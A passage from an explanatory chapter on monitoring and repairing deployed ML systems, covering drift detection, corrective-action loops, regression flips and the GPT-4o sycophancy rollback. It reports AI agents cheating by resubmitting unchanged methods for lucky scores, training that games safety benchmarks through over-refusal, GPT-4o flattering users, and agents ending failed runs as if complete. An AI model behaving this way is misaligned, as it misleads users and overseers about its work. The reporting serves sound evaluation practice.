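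Engineers call a fall in the failure rate as developers find and fix faults *reliability growth*. Cruise and Pony AI both show it, with Cruise's fitted rate dropping by about four fifths over the whole period. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues recommend further monitoring rather than a claim of progress. Waymo may still have improved, since the interval includes a fall of 5% a month, which would be substantial over two years.

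The disengagement rate can fall for reasons other than repairs. A company could move its tests to easier roads, or its safety drivers could become more willing to let the car continue. Disengagement counts also omit any dangerous behaviour that the driver didn't interrupt. Pan and colleagues warn against combining disengagements with collisions, which are much rarer and more severe. The data are too old to apply to today's cars, but the analysis would work equally well for an agent, with tool calls or hours of work in place of miles. Each retrained model or changed permission would count as a repair, and the team would compare the rates before and after it.

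No such records of language-model agents are publicly available, according to Pan and colleagues. Incident databases contain accounts of what went wrong, but not of how much people used the systems. Fifty reports about one assistant and five about another could mean that the first fails ten times as often, that it has ten times as many users, or that journalists pay more attention to it. A team can still search the accounts for failure modes it hadn't thought of.

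### Control charts

A team that checks its system every day needs to decide how bad a day has to be before someone investigates. Manufacturers use a control chart for this, a graph of the daily failure rate with limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. The usual limits are three standard deviations, or three sigma, on either side of the normal rate. With a normal failure rate *p* and *n* checked cases a day, they are

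*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If *p* is 2% and the team checks 1,000 cases a day, the standard deviation is 0.44 percentage points and the upper limit is about 3.3%. An alarm is triggered by 34 failures in a day, but not by 30. If the failure rate hasn't changed, a false alarm occurs about once every 400 days.

The chart detects large changes quickly but takes longer to detect small ones. If the true failure rate rises to 3%, each day has about a one-in-four chance of crossing the limit, so the team will wait about four days on average. If it rises to 2.5%, the average wait is about three weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small excesses from day to day, detects a lasting rise of this size sooner.

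The limits assume that cases are independent and that their mix is stable. If the daily rate has twice the expected variance, as Waymo's disengagements did, the 3.3% limit will produce a false alarm roughly every two months. The team can instead calculate the limits from the variation it observed over a normal period, or keep separate charts for the main slices.

### Drift and delayed labels

Drift is a change, after a system's release, in its inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If the maintenance company starts servicing another brand of pump, the technicians' questions change, but the assistant may answer the new ones just as well. If the manufacturer revises a procedure, the technicians ask the same questions, but an answer that used to be correct becomes wrong. Researchers call the second type *concept drift*, and monitoring only the questions can't detect it.

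A control chart of failures would detect both changes if they did any harm, but someone has to determine which outputs were wrong. A bank that uses a model to approve loans, for example, may wait years to learn which borrowers repay. Early labels are also misleading, because a borrower can default after three months but can't finish repaying a five-year loan until the end. The bank should group loans by the month it approved them and compare groups at the same age.

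Most of a system's failures can occur without any immediate sign. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had made a change with one of its tools, the last tool reply contained no explicit error, and the agent ended the conversation as if the work were complete.

Many teams therefore monitor the inputs. One common detector, the population stability index (PSI), divides the values of a feature, such as a customer's age, into bins. If *e*ᵢ is the share of the original data in bin *i* and *a*ᵢ is the share of today's data, the index is

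PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ).

The population stability index (PSI) compares the shares of old and new data that fall in each bin of a variable. It is zero if the shares are identical, and a value above 0.2 usually triggers an alarm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A third approach is to train a classifier to distinguish old data from new. The classifier should do no better than chance if nothing has changed.

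### False alarms

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often drift detectors raise an alarm when there is no drift. Singh drew a random batch for each of 30 simulated days from the same set of about 30,000 census records with 14 features, so every alarm was false. The table gives the number of days with an alarm, averaged over five repetitions.

| Records per day | PSI | Old-or-new classifier | KS test |
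|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

PSI raises alarms so often on small batches because records fall unevenly across bins by chance. With 50 records and ten bins that are equally full in the reference data, each bin should hold five records on average, but it is normal for one to hold two and another nine. This variation alone gives a single feature an average index of about 0.18, just under the threshold. Singh monitored 14 features, so chance would often push at least one of them over it.

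Monitoring many features causes false alarms with any detector. If a team tests 14 independent features each day at the 5% significance level, at least one will raise a false alarm on 51% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which reduces this to about 5% of days.

Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the published tables show identical counts with and without it. The uncorrected KS test should also have produced far more than 0.4 days of alarms if it tested all 14 features separately. The software may have already applied a correction by default, which could explain these results. The PSI results don't depend on whether it did.

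A detector that rarely raises false alarms may also miss real drift. When Singh gradually shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, another standard method, detected almost nothing with its default settings. All these results come from one dataset and an artificial change to one feature. A team can repeat the test on its own data by drawing batches from a period when the system worked well and counting the alarms.

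### Whether an alarm means lower accuracy

Singh didn't measure the accuracy of any model, so the experiment can't show whether real drift would have mattered. *DriftGuard* (2026) found that drift did matter in supply-chain forecasting. A mild shift in the data raised the average forecasting error from 4.8% to 12.6%, and a severe one raised it to 21.7%. These results don't show how many alarms in other applications come from harmless changes.

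*What Changed?* (2026) used artificial data streams to test detectors that monitor a model's errors instead of its inputs. Two of them, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting. A third, Page–Hinkley, could avoid false alarms only at a setting that missed every change in one of the streams. The detectors that could avoid false alarms on unchanging data still raised an alarm when only the inputs had changed and the rule the model had to learn was the same. Such an alarm may reflect a real loss of accuracy, because the new inputs can be harder, but it wrongly suggests that the model needs retraining. The paper's own monitor made no mistakes on these streams, though they are much simpler than data from a real product.

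None of these studies follows deployed systems to measure how often an alarm precedes a real loss of accuracy. As with a test oracle, most alarms can be false if real problems are rare. If accuracy drops on one day in 100, a detector that raises an alarm on 90% of those days and 5% of the others will be right in only about 15% of its alarms.

A team should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to label some recent cases, not as a reason to retrain the model. With 300 random cases and a normal failure rate of 2%, the upper three-sigma limit is 4.4%, so the sample will reveal a serious problem but probably not a slight one. It also makes sense to label a small random sample every day, even without an alarm, because a change such as a revised pump procedure doesn't affect the inputs that a drift detector monitors.

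## Corrective action: turning findings into a better model

Once a team has confirmed a failure and traced its cause, it still has to remove the cause and check that the failure doesn't come back. US defence engineers do this with a closed loop called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. The Navy issued a standard for it, MIL-STD-2155, in July 1985. A handbook replaced the standard in 1995 (EverySpec, *MIL-HDBK-2155, MILITARY HANDBOOK*, 1995).

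### The closed loop

The Reliability Analysis Center's *A Primer for DoD Reliability, Maintainability, Safety and Logistics Standards* (1992) describes the loop as follows.

1. Testers report every failure, with its symptoms, the test conditions and how long the item had been running.
2. An engineer verifies the report by repeating the failure or finding evidence of it, such as a leak.
3. Specialists look for the root cause.
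4. The team makes a correction, or records why it decided not to.
5. The team checks whether the correction worked. If it didn't, the analysis starts again.

For very expensive or complex equipment, a Failure Review Board oversees the process.

Most of the loop carries over to learned systems with small changes. Exposure, such as the number of requests, replaces running time, and a saved trace replaces the leak. The rule for closing a report needs a larger change. Under the standard, engineers can close a report once they agree that a correction is sound and have a plan for introducing it. They can calculate whether a thicker bracket will hold, but nobody can calculate all the effects of retraining a network, so a team should keep the report open until the new version passes its tests.

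### Choosing a repair

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a framework called REAL for connecting failures to repairs. They write the goal of a design as

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*,

meaning that under assumptions *D* about the environment, a system with specification *S* satisfies the requirements *R*. For a learned system, *S* includes the training data, the model, its decision thresholds and the code around it. A failure is a situation within *D* in which the system breaks *R*. The team can respond by changing *S*, by revising *D* or by rewriting *R*.

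| Repair | Cause it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the labels | Annotators made mistakes | The new labels follow the same unclear instructions |
| Collect data for a weak slice | The training data had too few such cases | The new examples share a misleading cue |
| Augment the data with altered copies | The model reacts to changes that shouldn't matter | Artificial fog differs from real fog |
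| Fine-tune (train further on selected examples) | The model lacks a narrow skill or misuses one it has | Other abilities get worse |
| Edit the weights directly | The model has learned one isolated falsehood | Related answers change too, or fail to change |
| Change the prompt or tools | An instruction is missing, or a permission is too broad | The change affects every request |
| Add a safeguard around the model | Some wrong outputs will remain after training | The safeguard intervenes needlessly |
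| Narrow the permitted use | The system can't handle some condition | Users ignore the limit |
| Rewrite the requirement | The requirement was vague or impossible | The failure disappears only on paper |

Narrowing the permitted use can also hide a failure without changing how the system behaves. Bennaceur and colleagues guard against this by asking whether the failure occurred under plausible conditions. If a car fails to detect a child in moderate fog, they count that as a real failure because people drive in such fog. An owner who excludes fog from the permitted use also needs a way to keep the car off the road when fog appears.

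### Repairing a simulated brake

Bennaceur and colleagues tried several repairs on a simulated car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians and conventional code to apply the brakes. The network often missed children, probably because it had seen too few similar examples in training.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | Detection score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short range |
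| Fine-tune on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions fell from 100% to 0% in the failing scenarios, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Fine-tune on 50 hand-labelled failures | The detector's confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures remained |
| Brake gently from 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
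| State limits on visibility, response time and confidence | The brake's guarantees became clearer |

The experiment supports matching the repair to the cause, since adding examples of children helped far more than using a larger network. The comparison between 1,000 and 50 examples is harder to interpret because the two sets came from different sources and there are no results for sizes in between.

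The explanation for the larger detector's failure is also doubtful. Bennaceur and colleagues blame its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels only about 2 cm in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, so something else probably delayed the braking.

The samples are so small that two collisions in 25 runs could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 26%. The 1,000 training examples came from the same simulator as the tests, so the perfect scores may not carry over to real roads. The results for gentle braking include collisions but not needless stops, which a 30% threshold would probably increase. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that REAL works better than another process, and no practitioners took part in the evaluation.

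### Repairing an agent without retraining

A team that can't retrain its agent's model can add a lesson to the prompt after every failure, such as a reminder to broaden the query when several searches find nothing. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that such lessons can do harm when the agent sees them all the time. When they deleted the lessons about failures from an agent's growing list, the agent's average score on new shopping tasks rose from 0.335 to 0.391. In one run with the lessons in place, the agent had found a suitable product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

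Their tool, Sentry, stores the lessons outside the prompt. When it detects a problem such as repeated steps, it shows the agent up to five relevant lessons. It then monitors the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent seems to have recovered.

To measure the effect, Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the point where Sentry was about to intervene, then continued each one with and without its advice. The run with advice scored higher in 74 pairs and lower in 25, and the other 101 pairs tied. The advice clearly helped on average. It may have made one run in eight worse, though some of those 25 losses could be due to chance, since two continuations of the same run can differ even when neither gets advice.

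The agent's model had only nine billion weights. Ji and colleagues expect the problem to grow as agents accumulate more lessons, but stronger models may be better at ignoring lessons that don't apply.

### Automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August, tested whether training could correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

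The agents' score was based on the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model whose score rises from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if the score on any one of them fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

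The best methods reduced all ten failures. On a benchmark the agents had never seen, the top-ranked method beat the original model in all ten cases. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke these failures, they beat the original model in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method searched for an average of 6.4 hours and beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The automated result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflates it.

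The scoring may also have widened the gap. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Under a geometric mean, a method scores zero if it fails to improve on even one benchmark. A researcher who saw that result might have fixed the problem on a second attempt.

The automated search was fairly cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost about $960 for 48 hours, not including the graphics processors. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

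All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could tell whether a repair had worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves vaguer tasks, where both people and agents could miss systematic mistakes and become falsely confident. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work. Even for the failures they studied, a check on three average scores could miss damage from the training to particular abilities.

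### Regressions and negative flips

Suppose an update fixes 50 of 1,000 test cases and breaks 30 others. Accuracy rises by two percentage points, but users who relied on the model for cases like those 30 are worse off, and they may have stopped checking its answers because the old version got them right.

Researchers call each of the 30 a negative flip, and they define the negative flip rate in two ways:

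- Over all cases, it is P(old version right and new version wrong). In the example, this is 30/1,000 = 3%.
- Among cases that the old version got right, it is P(new version wrong | old version right). If the old version was right on 800 cases, this is 30/800 = 3.75%.

In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) compared ways of updating an image classifier to recognise additional categories, using the rate over all cases. The old version misclassified 25.55% of ImageNet photographs in the original categories.

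| Training method | Negative flips | Error rate, original categories | Error rate, all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.15% | 28.40% | 32.88% |
| Imitate the old model where it was right (PCT-KL) | 8.09% | 27.73% | 32.69% |
| Imitate a group of models (ELODI) | 7.61% | 27.28% | 32.13% |
| Preserve the old categories' margins (MPT-KL) | 6.09% | 24.68% | 32.76% |

Adding categories can crowd the old ones, so that a small shift in the boundary between two categories changes the model's answer. Ricci and colleagues' method artificially raises the scores of the new categories during training, which forces the network to separate the old ones by a wider margin. The network also learns from the old model and from an extra new model, which has to be trained separately. The method removed a third of the negative flips with almost no change in the overall error rate. A variant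 reduced the flips slightly further, to 6.02%, but raised the overall error rate to 34.12%.

A team can also keep the old model in service and choose between the two models' answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions this approach in its review of the field. It is hard to know which answer to trust. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for warning signs in updates of open language models with seven to nine billion weights. In one example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

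Negative flips were common in programming. The published ranges imply that in each of the five main updates, the new version failed at least 8% of the HumanEval problems the old one had solved, and nearly 6% of those in another set, MBPP. No warning sign worked best for every task or update. The new model's confidence was most useful for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities the two versions gave to an answer helped more often. A team would have to test these signs on its own update and would need access to values that many companies don't reveal.

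Sheng and Lu had each model always choose the most probable next piece of text, so their flips were repeatable. In a system with random outputs, some flips happen by chance. If both versions pass a case in 90% of runs, a single comparison will show a negative flip 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of the time. Comparing two runs of the old version shows how many flips to expect when nothing has changed.

An update to one component may also break fewer answers than its own tests suggest. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines the effect of replacing the keyword search in a question-answering system. Each of three newer search methods lost relevant passages for 125 to 156 questions. Only 15 to 21% of these losses turned a right answer into a wrong one, mainly because the language model had already answered the other questions incorrectly. Across the three methods, 76 of the 79 answers that had been correct became wrong. A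 better language model would probably have answered more of the questions correctly before the change, leaving more answers that could break. It therefore makes sense to track regressions in both the search results and the final answers.

The team can build a regression suite from past failures and from important cases that already work. Metamorphic relations can extend the suite to unlabelled inputs.

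### Confirming a fix when outputs vary

Suppose an agent failed a task in 20% of runs, and a developer has changed its prompt. Even if the change did nothing, three reruns would all succeed 51% of the time (0.8³). The developer would need 14 successful reruns in a row to bring that chance below 5% (0.8¹⁴ = 4.4%). By the same calculation, the developer would need 29 for a failure that occurs in 10% of runs, and 299 for one that occurs in 1%.

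Fourteen clean reruns are good evidence that the change had some effect, but the agent may still fail. If the change only reduced the failure rate from 20% to 5%, all 14 reruns will succeed about 49% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, a developer has to run 299 tests without a failure.

The original 20% estimate may also be wrong. If it came from two failures in ten runs, the true rate could have been as low as 2.5%, and an unrepaired agent would then pass all 14 reruns about 70% of the time. The developer should run the old and new versions side by side under the same conditions, which also keeps a change in an outside service from skewing the comparison.

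Trying several repairs makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If a developer tests ten useless changes with 14 reruns each, there is a 36% chance that at least one will pass them all. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by their agents, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance. As with suspicious slices, the team should check the winning repair on fresh tests and report only that result. After release, reliability growth can provide further evidence that the repairs work.

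### When a test becomes the target

A test is less informative once developers have used it to guide a repair. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had their agents improve resistance to hidden instructions using one benchmark instead of several. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same weakness, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and left the model worse than before training on the other (−11.9%).

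Chen and colleagues found the same problem with harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Three teams of agents each worked on a different benchmark, and their gains hardly carried over to the other benchmarks. A model can also score well on such a test by refusing nearly everything. On one benchmark, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 28.6%. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers could exclude these methods only because they tested harmless requests separately.

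Using several benchmarks helped, but ranking highest on them may not have made a method safer than ranking near the middle. Chen and colleagues tested four methods from different points in the ranking for deception in simulated conversations, where a lower score is safer. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle scored 5.4 and the top-ranked method scored 5.7, though the last two scores are statistically indistinguishable. Chen and colleagues examined only two failures this way and leave open whether the benefit levels off.

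The usual remedy is to keep some tests out of the repair process. A team can use one set of cases to develop repairs, another to choose among them and a third to measure the chosen one. Chen and colleagues used their unseen benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so they relied on the simulated conversations for the final check. The team should also keep closely related cases in the same set. If one customer reported the same problem in 20 slightly different ways, splitting those reports between sets would make the final test too easy.

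This separation was missing when Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the early version reached 65% on simulated conversations, close to the released model's 72%. But the same kind of conversation had guided the choice of examples, so the result probably overstates how close the two models are in general.

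### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that passed its tests but had to be withdrawn. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

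Before OpenAI released the update, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Safety tests focused on direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems. Some expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried mainly about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

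OpenAI's early explanation is that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone were harmful together. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. This is plausible, but OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The user trial was also a poor safeguard because its measures included these ratings, so the same preference for agreeable answers could influence both the training and the test.

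Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The next day it began rolling back to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was quick and reduced much of the harm, and the rollback removed the faulty version while engineers worked on a longer-term repair.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to let behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a release even when user trials look good. It began adding sycophancy tests, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

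Giving testers' doubts more weight would probably have stopped this release. It may also delay harmless ones, and it's unclear from the account how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI could find out by recording testers' warnings before every release and comparing them with the problems users later report.
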